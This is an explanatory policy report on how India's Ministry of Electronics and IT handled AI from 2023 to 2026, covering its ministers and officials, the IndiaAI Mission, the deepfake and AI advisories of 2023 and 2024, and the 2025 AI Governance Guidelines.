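# India's IT ministry and AI: what its ministers and officials said and did, 2023 to 2026

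## The ministry's offices, the people who held them and the powers they had

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) handles the internet, computing and electronics manufacturing for India's central government, and leads its policy on artificial intelligence. In April 2023 the ministry told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. By July 2026 its most senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, thought the time had probably come to consider one, The Pioneer reported in *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). In between, the ministry wrote to companies about their duties, published guidelines, changed the rules for online platforms and paid for computing power, while its ministers and officials regularly gave speeches and interviews. Only some of what they said became policy. How much a statement mattered depended partly on the speaker's office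 and partly on whether anything with legal force followed.

### Who decides what

The cabinet minister heads the ministry and answers for it in Parliament. Ashwini Vaishnaw has held the post since July 2021. The ministry makes its rules on his authority, and he takes proposals for new laws or large programmes to the Cabinet, where the senior ministers decide together. The Cabinet Secretariat's *List of Council of Ministers with Portfolios* (2024), the order that distributed posts after that year's general election, also assigns him the railways and the ministry of information and broadcasting.

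Jitin Prasada is a Minister of State, or junior minister, at MeitY. The 2024 order places him under Vaishnaw, and he divides his time between MeitY and the commerce ministry. Some Ministers of State have "independent charge", meaning they run a ministry with no cabinet minister above them, but neither Prasada nor his predecessor, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, was given it at MeitY. A Minister of State can speak for the ministry, sign its answers to Parliament and handle subjects the cabinet minister assigns, but a policy he announces is not binding until the ministry formally issues it.

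The Secretary is the ministry's administrative head and the minister's chief adviser. Officials draft under his supervision, and he carries out the minister's decisions. Krishnan described the limits of this power in July 2026, after reporters asked him when an AI law might appear. He said "what we can do is prepare draft legislation" and would not comment on the timing.

The head of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI funding programme, manages a budget but has no regulatory power. Formally, a division of Digital India Corporation, a company under the ministry, carries out the Mission, according to the exam-coaching site Vision IAS (2025). Abhishek Singh, who ran the Mission until 2026, was also an Additional Secretary in MeitY, one rank below Krishnan. He therefore reported to Krishnan, who reported to Vaishnaw. A MeitY event in January 2025 followed the same order of rank. Vaishnaw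 made the announcements about the Mission while Prasada and Singh attended, according to Digital India's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025).

The prime minister picks the ministers, and the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet, which he chairs, approves senior officials. A change of official at MeitY is therefore weak evidence of what Vaishnaw wanted, although the ministry can propose names. For example, MeitY asked to keep an official on as acting head of Digital India Corporation for six months from July 2025, and the committee agreed, according to an order from the Department of Personnel and Training, the government's personnel office.

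### The people and their dates

Vaishnaw is a former civil servant who went into business and then politics. He became minister for information technology, telecommunications and the railways in 2021 (Tech Observer, *Cabinet Reshuffle*). Prasada took charge on 11 June 2024 (ThePrint, *Jitin Prasada takes charge as MoS IT*), a day after the order that left Chandrasekhar off the list of ministers.

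Krishnan has been Secretary since 11 September 2023, according to the website of TNGIM 2024, an investors' meeting in Tamil Nadu, where he had spent much of his career. He replaced Alkesh Kumar Sharma, who retired on 31 August, according to BusinessWorld. So Krishnan had no part in the ministry's statement of April 2023. Of the people in the table below, only Vaishnaw and Chandrasekhar were ministers in MeitY at the time.

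Singh's first day at the Mission is harder to date. Inc42's *Risk Of Not Investing In AI Is Greater Than Investing In AI* calls him the Mission's chief executive about a month after it opened a competition for AI applications. The government says the competition opened on 13 August 2024, which puts him in the post by September 2024.

In the table, "batch" means the year an officer joined the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), the career service that fills most senior posts in central and state government.

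| Office | Holder | In office | Background | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Ashwini Vaishnaw | Since July 2021 | IAS, 1994 batch, resigned 2010; manager at GE Transportation and Siemens; founded two car-parts factories; in the upper house since 2019 | Tech Observer |
| Minister of State | Rajeev Chandrasekhar | July 2021 to June 2024 | Engineer and telecoms entrepreneur | Cabinet Secretariat (departure) |
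| Minister of State | Jitin Prasada | Since 11 June 2024 | Career politician; junior minister in an earlier Congress-led government | ThePrint (start) |
| Secretary | S. Krishnan | Since 11 September 2023 | IAS, 1989 batch; ran Tamil Nadu's industries department from 2020 to 2023 | TNGIM 2024 |
| Head of the IndiaAI Mission | Abhishek Singh | By September 2024 to the order of 31 March 2026 | IAS, 1995 batch; engineer; several earlier posts running MeitY's digital agencies | Inc42 (start) |
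| Head of the IndiaAI Mission | Saurabh Vijay | Since June 2026 | IAS, 1998 batch; civil engineer; formerly in Maharashtra's finance department | See below |

Krishnan was still Secretary on 4 December 2026, when IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026) quoted him under that title. The two ministers were very probably still in office in early December too. PMINDIA, the prime minister's website, listed both in office on 25 August, and on 19 November a cabinet reshuffle was still only speculation in the Hindi press, where the newspaper Patrika (2026) said one was possible at the end of the year or early in 2027. The only evidence that Vijay was in office is the news of his appointment in June.

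### The IndiaAI Mission and its change of leadership

The Union Cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees). Digital India's *Global IndiaAI Summit* gives this as 1.25 billion US dollars. The money is for computing capacity, foundation models (large general-purpose AI systems), datasets, applications, skills, finance for start-ups, and safe AI.

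The Mission works through subsidies. It offers Indian start-ups and universities computing time at a low price. According to Asianet Newsable (2026), it covers the computing costs of the teams it has chosen to build Indian models, and sets aside a further 25% of that amount for data and staff. A company that doesn't want the subsidies can ignore the Mission. The head influences AI in India by choosing whom to fund and on what conditions, and by advising the Secretary and the minister.

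On 31 March 2026 the Appointments Committee moved Singh to the National Testing Agency, which runs India's main university entrance examinations. Little evidence suggests that the move was a punishment for the India AI Impact Summit, which the government had held in February, although Business Today (2026) recalled criticism of the summit's logistics and security when it reported the transfer. Tech Observer's *Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI chief, named NTA Director General in reshuffle* found no official document that tied the transfer to the summit, and the new job was a step up, with the rank and pay of a Secretary. Singh had also been in the ministry since October 2019. An order from the Department of Personnel and Training (2024) had already set 20 June 2026 as the latest date for the end of his posting in central government, so the transfer brought his departure from MeitY forward by less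 than twelve weeks.

The government had not arranged a successor. The post stayed empty for about two months, until Saurabh Vijay's appointment, which Indian Mandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026) reported on 2 June. Vijay was already the full-time chief executive of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the national biometric identity system, and he took on the Mission as an "additional charge", or second post. Singh had also held the Mission post as an additional charge, as Elets eGov's *Abhishek Singh* noted when he became head of the National Informatics Centre, the government's computing service. But Singh's other work included AI policy in the ministry, whereas Vijay came from an identity agency. The Mission also got a new second-in-command that week, when Sudeep Shrivastava, a Joint Secretary in MeitY, became chief operating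 officer. Krishnan has meanwhile represented the programme in public. In November 2026 he launched a set of language and speech models built by a Mission-backed start-up, as IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported.

### From a speech to an Act of Parliament

MeitY has several ways of telling companies what it wants, and the consequences of ignoring them vary greatly. The table lists the methods from weakest to strongest.

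| Instrument | Who can issue it | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, interview or social media post | Any minister or official | Nothing |
| Written reply | The minister or Minister of State, to a member of Parliament | Nothing; the reply informs Parliament and gives companies no orders |
| Guidelines | The ministry | No penalty; the company may lose goodwill |
| Advisory | The ministry, by letter to companies | No penalty of its own, but the ministry may argue that the company has broken a rule |
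| Rule under the Information Technology Act | The central government, through MeitY, by notice in the official gazette | A platform can lose its protection from liability for users' content |
| Bill passed by Parliament | Both houses, with the president's assent | Whatever penalties the new Act contains |

A rule is a large step up from an advisory. The Information Technology Act of 2000 allows the central government to make rules that fill in its details. The government must lay these rules before Parliament, which can amend or annul them, but they take effect without a vote. Vaishnaw's ministry can therefore change the law for online platforms within weeks, but its rules cannot go beyond the Act. A general licence for AI models, or a new regulator with power over every industry, would need a statute. The ministry controls only the first stage of that process, in which its officials draft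 the bill. The Cabinet then has to approve it, the minister has to find time for it in Parliament, and both houses have to pass it.

Parliament has voted on neither guidelines nor advisories, and neither carries a fine. Digital India's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* announced the AI Governance Guidelines, a voluntary framework for companies. In an advisory, the ministry tells particular companies how it interprets their existing duties, as it did in its AI advisory of March 2024. Advisories have practical force because of the Act's safe harbour provision.

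### Safe harbour

Section 79 of the Act protects "intermediaries", services such as social media platforms that handle other people's content, from liability for that content. The protection has conditions, and the IT Rules of 2021 set out many of them.

Suppose a user posts a faked video in which a well-known banker recommends a fraudulent investment, and a viewer loses her savings. She can sue the user. If she also sues the platform, it can argue that it only hosted the video, and section 79 will normally defeat her claim if the platform has met its duties. These include publishing its terms of use, appointing someone to hear complaints, and removing unlawful material when a court or a competent authority orders it to. Since February 2026, platforms have had three hours to remove AI-generated material after such an order, The Pioneer reported. If the platform leaves the video up for a week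 after an order, it can no longer rely on section 79. It must then defend the case on its merits, but it is not automatically convicted or fined, because the viewer must still show that it shares the blame under ordinary law. A platform with hundreds of millions of users could face a great many such cases.

An advisory puts pressure on platforms because they risk losing safe harbour under Section 79 if they fail to meet their duties. If the ministry writes that those duties include a new precaution, a platform that disagrees can wait for a court to decide, but it may learn afterwards that it had no protection. Many legal departments will prefer to comply. The pressure is weaker on a company that only builds AI models, because Section 79 covers content that comes from someone else, and it is far from clear that a chatbot's own answer does. The threat of losing safe harbour has no force against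 a developer that never had it, which is one practical reason a government might want a separate AI law.

### Reading a written reply

Many of the clearest statements on AI policy come from ministries' answers to written questions from Members of Parliament. Each answer goes out under the name of the minister or the Minister of State, but ministry officials write it, usually from earlier answers on the same subject. Senior officials check it before the minister approves it.

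The ministry used the same stock passage from its files, rather than personally written statements, in replies to both houses of parliament. In December 2024 the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2024), received a reply on the IndiaAI Mission that gave the five themes, closing date and 900 entries of the mission's competition for AI applications. A reply to the lower house, in the records of the Parliament of India, contains the same passage word for word, apart from a few missing spaces.

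A written reply is therefore good evidence of the ministry's agreed position on the day, but poor evidence of what Vaishnaw, Chandrasekhar or Prasada privately thought. It is unlikely to contradict the minister's view outright, because he approved it and misleading Parliament is a serious matter. In an interview, a minister speaking freely may reveal a view that his officials have not yet put into any document, and may never. Where a reply and an interview disagree, the reply is the safer guide to what the ministry was doing at the time, but the interview may prove to be an early sign of change if a draft, rule or bill follows.

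## No law, then a permission requirement: April 2023 to June 2024

### The written reply of April 2023 and regulation by user harm

On 5 April 2023, four months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence". He was answering a written question from Shyam Singh Yadav, a member, about whether the government would regulate AI. A few days earlier, Sridhar Vembu, who ran the Indian software company Zoho, had urged the government to intervene and warned that millions of jobs were at risk, according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*.

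In the same reply, which Deccan Herald reported, Vaishnaw listed AI's risks as bias and discrimination in decisions, breaches of privacy, opaque systems and doubt about who is responsible when AI does harm. He did not fully explain why these risks needed no law. He said that public bodies had begun to set standards for responsible AI, and that NITI Aayog, the government's think tank, had published papers on it. He also expected AI to have a "kinetic effect" on business, as quoted in The Morung Express' *Not considering law to regulate AI growth in country*. Much of the rest of the reply listed public projects, such as a shared computing platform for AI research, and presented the ministry mainly as a sponsor of AI.

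Vaishnaw softened this position within six weeks. On 16 May he said every country was looking for a regulatory framework. The government was now considering one for services like ChatGPT, covering biased algorithms and copyright, and would draft any law with like-minded countries, according to TNN's *India for international framework to regulate AI platforms like ChatGPT* (2023).

In June 2023, Chandrasekhar said of AI, "We will regulate it through the prism of user harm", as Udayavani's *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm* reported. Under this approach, a company could build any model without asking permission, but once it offered a service to Indians, it would have to prevent that service from harming them. For example, it would have to answer for a chatbot that led users into a fraud.

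In the April reply, Vaishnaw had ruled out a law on AI and limits on its growth, while Chandrasekhar was talking about the duties of companies that run online services. MeitY could impose such duties through the IT Rules. Anurag Mehra, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, therefore overstated the change in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Mehra, 2023) by calling it a U-turn from no regulation to regulation in two months.

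But Chandrasekhar also wanted a statute. At a consultation in Mumbai, he promised "guardrails for AI" and said "we are going to prescribe that in the DIA", according to Magzter's *New Tech to Face Regulation Wall in User Harm Cases*. The DIA was the Digital India Act, a planned replacement for the Information Technology Act that would have covered the internet in general. Around the time of the April reply, the ministry had published an outline of the Act that mentioned the "regulation of high-risk AI systems", as Mohanty and Sahu (2024) pointed out in *India’s Advance on AI Regulation*. The April reply was therefore accurate only in the narrow sense that the ministry was not planning a law about AI alone. Yadav could not have learned from it that the ministry was planning a broader law that included AI.

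The difference had no practical effect because the Digital India Act did not become law. By March 2024 the ministry had not published a draft, according to the Internet Governance Project, a US research group.

On 6 December 2023 Chandrasekhar answered another written question about AI policy. Officials had copied the April sentence on AI's risks into his answer word for word, as MeitY's *Problems Arising by the Use of AI* (2023) shows, but they left out the sentence that ruled out a law. The omission is only weak evidence of a change of mind, since the three members had asked about plans and policies, not specifically about a law. Chandrasekhar said that AI needed "guardrails for ethical & safe use" and pointed to existing Indian laws: the Information Technology Act, the IT Rules and a new Act on personal data.

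### Deepfakes: a promised regulation and an advisory

In early November 2023, a deepfake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna spread widely. Deepfakes are AI-made images, videos or recordings that imitate real people. MeitY responded with an advisory telling the largest social media companies to look for deepfakes and remove them within 36 hours of a report, according to Odisha News Times' *Union Government issues advisory to social media intermediaries to identify misinformation*. On 17 November, Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned the country about deepfakes.

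Vaishnaw and Chandrasekhar then met the technology companies on consecutive days and announced different plans. On 23 November Vaishnaw called deepfakes a new threat to democracy and announced a regulation to hold both their creators and the platforms accountable. Asia News Network's *New regulation to tackle deepfake soon, platforms to be held accountable* (2023) reported that he hoped to have it drafted within a few weeks. His ministry also promised a list of actions within ten days on detecting deepfakes, stopping their spread, reporting them and raising public awareness, according to India Education Diary's *Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Engages Stakeholders on Deepfake Concerns*.

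Chandrasekhar relied on the existing rules. On 24 November he gave platforms seven days to align their terms of use with the IT Rules. On 5 December he said that advisories would follow within two days and that the ministry was also actively considering amended rules (Firstpost, *GOI to roll out advisory for social media platforms to battle misinformation*, 2023).

The advisory went out on 26 December, almost three weeks late. Chandrasekhar summarised it for the upper house in February, in a reply published as MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024). Platforms were to tell users what the rules prohibited, both at registration and at every login. They were also to find and remove impersonations, including deepfakes, and keep out advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps. The ministry warned that a platform that failed to comply would lose safe harbour.

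JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023) noted at the time that Vaishnaw's regulation had not yet appeared, even as a draft. Pramod Tiwari, the member who put the February question, asked whether the government was planning a new policy or an amendment. Chandrasekhar answered with a long account of the existing rules, the newest from April 2023. The ministry did not make binding rules for AI-generated content until February 2026, more than two years after Vaishnaw had said regulation would take weeks.

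On deepfakes, the junior minister's statements were the better guide to what the ministry would do. One likely reason is that he had already told Parliament that deepfakes were a form of misinformation, which the IT Rules banned. If he was right, the new regulation was unnecessary, and the ministry only needed to send platforms a letter reminding them of their existing duty.

### The Gemini answer and the advisory of 1 March 2024

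In February 2024 a journalist asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterized as fascist", according to *India advises pre approval for new AI deployments by tech firms*. On 23 February Chandrasekhar said on X that the answer broke the IT Rules and several provisions of the criminal law.

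Google said the next day that it had worked quickly to address the problem, and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics. Chandrasekhar wrote in response that "'Sorry Unreliable' does not exempt from law", as Cyprus Mail's *India asks tech firms to seek approval before releasing unreliable AI tools* (2024) reported. Vaishnaw said at an event that Google had to train its models properly and that "racial biases and many other biases will not be tolerated", according to *Under testing AI models must get govt permission before deployment*.

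On Friday 1 March, a week after Chandrasekhar's first post, the ministry issued a new advisory, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). It required companies to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering an "under-testing / unreliable" AI model to Indian users. Companies also had to label the model's output as possibly wrong, and the ministry suggested using a pop-up. The word "unreliable", days after Google had used "reliable" in its defence, suggests that officials had Gemini in mind.

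The ministry asked for several other things in the same letter:

- Companies had to make sure that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten "the integrity of the electoral process". Voting in the general election was to begin seven weeks later.
- A company whose tool could produce a deepfake had to mark the output with a permanent label or identifier, so that others could trace where it came from.
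- Companies had to tell users what would happen to them if they dealt in unlawful material.
- Everyone had to comply immediately and report to the ministry within 15 days.

The ministry did not explain how to apply for permission, who would decide, by what standard or how quickly. It addressed the letter to "all intermediaries / platforms" but sent it to only eight, according to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024). These were Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google (for YouTube and Gemini), Twitter, Snap, Microsoft (for LinkedIn and OpenAI) and the Indian company ShareChat. The ministry did not publish the letter.

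The ministry admitted that the advisory was not legally binding, but Chandrasekhar said it was "signalling that this is the future of regulation", according to TechCrunch's *India reverses AI stance, requires government approval for model launches*. The permission clause was therefore probably not a drafting accident. An official later suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the advisory was the result of another agency's influence, not MeitY's own idea. The claim is difficult to check because they kept their interviewees anonymous and do not name the agency. It could be true, since they found that parts of the government wanted far more regulation than MeitY did, but Chandrasekhar defended the advisory in public as if it were his own.

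### The posts of 4 March and the critics

Technology companies reacted angrily. Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". Start-up founders complained that only giant corporations could afford the testing and approval process. Others feared a new "licence raj", Indians' name for the system of permits that held back private business before the 1991 reforms.

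Chandrasekhar replied on X on 4 March that the advisory was aimed at "significant platforms" and that the permission requirement "will not apply to startups". Rediff Money's *AI Advisory* (2024) reported that he called permission, labels and warnings an "insurance policy" for the large platforms, because consumers could otherwise sue them. In a second post, he complained of "noise and confusion" from people who ought to know better.

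Vaishnaw told a press conference that the advisory would apply to social media platforms and not to platforms in healthcare or agriculture, according to The Wire (2024). He also said that it was not a "regulatory framework" and only asked companies to test a model before launching it. Chandrasekhar had exempted companies by size rather than industry, so a large hospital chain with an untested diagnostic chatbot would have needed permission under his version but not under Vaishnaw's.

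Neither exemption was in the letter, and lawyers doubted whether a minister could add one on social media. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, questioned the legal standing of comments from a personal X account. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, pointed out that neither the Act nor the IT Rules defines a "platform", and that no law defines an "unreliable" model. Every chatbot makes mistakes, so on a plain reading the clause covered every chatbot.

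The legal basis was the most serious weakness. In the letter the ministry cited no provision that lets the government demand approval in advance. Chandrasekhar answered that platforms were already liable when an untested model enabled unlawful content, and that asking for permission was a way to protect themselves. Sinha had two good replies: no law allows the ministry to protect a company that breaks the law, and if permission really was a form of insurance, it made little sense to deny it to start-ups. The comparison with insurance also fails because an insurer promises to pay when something goes wrong, and the ministry had promised nothing. A consumer could have sued a platform with permission just as easily as one without it.

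The Internet Governance Project objected to the focus on large companies. Krutrim, an Indian rival to ChatGPT, had also launched with answers full of errors and invented facts, but attracted much less attention than Gemini. Chandrasekhar does not seem to have answered this objection. It is fair, since a false answer does the same damage to a user whatever the size of the company.

### The replacement of 15 March

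On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. It dropped the permission requirement and the status reports, the first of which had been due the next day. Companies could offer unreliable or under-tested models as long as they first labelled the "possible inherent fallibility or unreliability of the output", according to The Indian Express' *Centre scraps requirement to seek its nod before launching ‘untested’ AI*.

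A hypothetical five-person start-up in Pune is testing a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about their rental contracts. This example assumes that the start-up counts as an intermediary or platform, although there are doubts about whether chatbots do.

| What the start-up had to do | Text of 1 March | Chandrasekhar's posts of 4 March | Text of 15 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get government permission for the trial | Yes | No | No |
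| Warn users that answers may be wrong | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Put an identifier on output that could serve as misinformation | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Report to the ministry | Yes, by 16 March | Unclear | No |

On 1 March the founders would have had to take the chatbot offline and write to the ministry, without knowing what to send or how long they would wait. They would have had to learn of the advisory from the news, because the ministry had not written to them. After the posts of 4 March they could probably have switched the chatbot back on, but they would have been relying on a minister's word that contradicted the advisory, which his ministry had not changed. The posts also left it unclear whether the advisory's other duties applied to them. Chandrasekhar had said that the whole advisory was "aimed at" significant platforms, but he had clearly exempted start-ups only from seeking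 permission. From 15 March they could have run the trial with a warning on the screen.

The start-up exemption never appeared in an official text. The ministry dropped the permission requirement for everyone, including Google, and applied the remaining duties to all intermediaries and platforms regardless of size. It also made some requirements stricter. The law firm JSA compared the two texts in *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) and found that platforms now had to keep out content unlawful under any Indian law, not just under the Information Technology Act and its rules. The identifiers also had to make it possible to identify anyone who later altered a deepfake.

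The ministry still did not define "unreliable". IPRMENTLAW (2024), a website on media law, observed that it was also unclear whether a company needed a pop-up or only a line of small print, like the one under ChatGPT's text box.

Karthik Nachiappan, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, took a kinder view in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, reading the quick reversal as a sign of agility. The ministry did correct itself faster than many governments would have. But it had no power to require permission, and it could have found most of the objections by showing a draft to a few lawyers and founders before 1 March.

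### Chandrasekhar's departure

Chandrasekhar stood for the Lok Sabha in Thiruvananthapuram, the capital of Kerala, and on 4 June 2024 lost to Shashi Tharoor of the Congress party by about 16,000 votes. His term in the upper house had ended in April, and a minister in India can serve for only six months without a seat in Parliament. Modi could have found him another seat but left him out of the new government. In March 2025 Chandrasekhar became head of the Kerala branch of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party.

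When he left office, the ministry had published neither the Digital India bill that was to contain his guardrails nor the framework for regulating AI that he had promised in February 2024. The advisory of 15 March was still in force that November, according to Mohanty and Sahu. By then Vaishnaw, who had told Parliament in 2023 that no law was under consideration, had proposed a "new AI law" to cover contracts between creators and publishers.

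## Guidelines, public computing and labelling rules: June 2024 to March 2026

### What Parliament heard about an AI law

On 31 July 2024, seven weeks after replacing Chandrasekhar, Prasada answered two members of the Lok Sabha who had asked how the government was regulating AI. In the written reply, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said that AI needed "guardrails" and pointed to the IT Rules and the data protection Act, much as Chandrasekhar had done. He added that an advisory group of officials, executives and academics was working on an Indian framework for regulating AI, but did not say whether it would lead to a law.

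Rajeev Shukla, a member of the Rajya Sabha, asked more directly whether the government was planning a law on AI and, if not, why not. Vaishnaw answered neither question in his written statement of 6 December 2024, *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (MeitY, 2024). He cited a Stanford University ranking that put India among the top four countries in AI, named false answers, bias, misinformation and deepfakes as risks, and repeated the passage on the IT Rules from Prasada's July reply almost word for word.

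Five days later, Vaishnaw went further when he answered a follow-up question aloud in the Lok Sabha. He said the government was "open to the idea" of a new law if the House agreed and society reached a consensus, according to The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024). The member had asked about AI, but Vaishnaw talked mostly about fake news, the accountability of people who spread it and the need to protect free speech, so he may have been thinking more of a law on misinformation than one on AI.

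The ministry gave a clear answer a year later, when Prasada told the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025 that, according to the new AI Governance Guidelines, India did not need a "horizontal" (cross-sector) AI law "at this stage". He said this matched the government's overall approach, as the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025) reported. Vaishnaw's refusal in April 2023 had no such time limit. With Prasada's wording, the ministry could change its mind without contradicting him, as Krishnan did in July 2026.

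Prasada also said that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". This was misleading because the Guidelines are voluntary, and he said in the same statement that they created no audits, appeals or oversight bodies.

### Krishnan's case for existing law

Krishnan made a fuller case for waiting than either minister did. When the ministry released the Guidelines on 5 November 2025, he said that "regulation is not the priority today", but that the government "will not be found wanting" if the need for a law arose, according to Outlook Business' *Govt to Focus on Innovation in AI Space, Regulate When Required*. On 16 December he told a meeting of Assocham, a business association, that India already had many laws and that "my own inclination always is to avoid putting in a new law", as The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI*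 (2025) reported.

Krishnan said India wanted to use AI in farming, manufacturing, healthcare and finance, rather than to own the most computing power. On this view, a rule that slows adoption would deprive India of the benefit it wants. He then argued that existing laws, such as those on data protection and intellectual property, already dealt with a fair amount of the harm. Vaishnaw had made the same point about data in the Lok Sabha that month. He said anyone who used Indians' personal data would need their consent and a clearly defined purpose, according to Lokmat Times' *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law*. Krishnan thought the government could regulate later if something else went wrong.

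The claim about existing law is the weakest part of this. The Guidelines say that the exceptions in Indian copyright law might not cover much of the training of modern AI models, so the law applies to training mainly by exposing developers to lawsuits. They also say that the Information Technology Act does not make clear how its categories apply to AI developers. The government had notified the data protection rules only in November 2025, so nobody yet knew how well they would work. On acting quickly when harm appeared, Vaishnaw had promised in November 2023 to produce a regulation on deepfakes within weeks, but it was still a draft when Krishnan spoke.

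Using existing law therefore involved a good deal of new legislation. This does not prove that India needed a separate AI law, since the ministry could fill a gap in an old Act by amending it, as the committee recommended.

### The AI Governance Guidelines

The Guidelines took about two years to write. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group under Ajay Sood, its Principal Scientific Adviser, and a subcommittee's draft went out for comment in January 2025. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a second committee to revise it, under Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) lists among the committee's members Singh and two other ministry officials, a telecoms official, two fellows of NITI Aayog, a technology lawyer and a co-founder of iSPIRT, a software industry think tank. Digital India also listed a Microsoft researcher,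 Kalika Bali, who was an adviser to the Mission. Nobody on the committee represented a consumer or civil liberties group. Krishnan said the report supported the government's position, but his own staff had helped write it and he had signed the foreword.

The January draft focused on reducing risks, while the final version put more weight on innovation. Ravindran said the committee avoided the word "regulation" because it did not want people to think the document "throttles AI adoption", according to LexisNexis' *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025).

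The committee adapted its seven principles, or "sutras", from a report for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. They are trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandable by design, and safety, resilience and sustainability. Innovation over restraint sounds the most radical, but the committee applied it only when "all other things" are equal, which they rarely are. Its recommendations fall into six areas:

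- **Infrastructure:** cheaper computing, more data, and links between AI and public digital systems such as Aadhaar, the national identity system.
- **Capacity building:** training for officials, police, students and the public.
- **Policy and regulation:** a review of existing laws, followed by targeted amendments. For example, India bans tests to find out the sex of a foetus, and the committee feared that people could misuse AI that reads medical scans to get round the ban.
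- **Risk mitigation:** an Indian system for classifying risks, a national database of AI incidents, and human oversight of important decisions.
- **Accountability:** liability that depends on a company's role, the level of risk and how much care it took.
- **Institutions:** an AI Governance Group of ministries and regulators, an expert committee to advise it, and a larger role for the AI Safety Institute.

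Companies still have to obey existing law, but nearly everything else is voluntary, including codes of practice, technical standards, self-certification and public reports on risk. The committee suggested rewarding companies that take part, for instance with government endorsements. It advised regulators not to require approvals or licences unless necessary, nearly the opposite of the permission requirement the ministry announced and withdrew in March 2024. Some voluntary measures might become compulsory as the industry matured.

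The committee also explained the "techno-legal" approach, Vaishnaw's term for governing AI with both technical tools and legal rules. The approach builds legal requirements into software. For example, a data-sharing system can block the release of a person's records unless it holds a digital token showing her consent. This works for requirements that a computer can check, but it is much harder to write code that decides whether a loan refusal was unfair.

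In Murali Krishnan's *India charts its own course on AI regulation* (2025), a report for the German broadcaster DW, Amlan Mohanty, who helped draft the Guidelines, said that self-regulation gave developers more freedom to innovate. Yash Shah, who runs a software company, gave the example of a financial start-up in Bengaluru that could introduce AI for lending decisions faster than it could under EU rules. He is probably right about the speed, but an applicant whom the system wrongly turned down would care more about who had to explain the decision. The Guidelines' main provision for this is a complaints procedure that the lender is free not to set up.

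Pawan Duggal, a cybersecurity expert, said in the same report that companies could ignore the Guidelines without legal consequences, and called for a dedicated law. Urvashi Aneja, who runs the research firm Digital Futures Lab, said the Guidelines did not address job losses or market concentration. That is slightly unfair, because the committee named market concentration as a risk and wanted the AI Safety Institute to study AI's effects on labour and competition, though it proposed little to deal with either.

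Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, thought the Guidelines achieved little beyond giving the government a framework to present at the February summit. He was right that they lacked detail on liability, since the committee set out factors for dividing blame but left the rules for later. The committee was more specific about what the ministry should do next, and the most useful test of the Guidelines is whether the ministry made the legal amendments the committee called for.

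### Chips, models and the summit

The ministry was much less hesitant about spending money. Under Singh, the IndiaAI Mission subsidised access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. On 31 August 2025 it was offering 38,231 GPUs to start-ups, researchers and developers, according to the Guidelines. Almost six months later, on 15 February 2026, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) still put the number at "38,000+", against a target of 100,000. Tech Observer reported that the government promised at the summit to add another 20,000 within weeks, which would bring the total to about 58,000. These figures count the chips on offer, some of which may be idle.

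The Mission's other results were also mostly at an early stage. It had chosen four start-ups to build Indian foundation models by August 2025, and 12 teams by the time Singh left. According to the Guidelines, the first four receive support worth up to 25% of their computing costs, 40% as grants and 60% in exchange for equity, so the state would own part of the companies it helped. Thirty AI applications had reached the prototype stage. AIKosh, the Mission's data library, grew faster, from 1,500 datasets to more than 9,500 by February. The February paper describes a network of 570 data labs, which train people to prepare data for AI, but lists only 27 as "established".

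Vaishnaw made larger claims. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, he placed India in the "first bouquet of AI Nations" and stressed the spread of AI through the economy, according to Digital India (2026). In the December 2024 statement he had cited as evidence the Stanford ranking, which combines 42 indicators, and India's 24% share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These figures are good evidence that a great many people in India work with AI, but not that Indian models can compete with the best American or Chinese ones. Krishnan's claim that India was aiming for useful applications rather than dominance in computing fits the Mission's results better.

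The Mission also houses the AI Safety Institute. The drafting committee wanted it to test AI systems, draft standards, advise regulators and represent India in the international network of such institutes. It would have no power to punish companies, because enforcement would stay with the regulators. It is unclear how ready the institute is. Krishnan wrote in his foreword to the Guidelines that the Mission had already set it up, but the government's February paper listed it among the institutions the Guidelines recommended setting up. The discrepancy may only be due to careless drafting.

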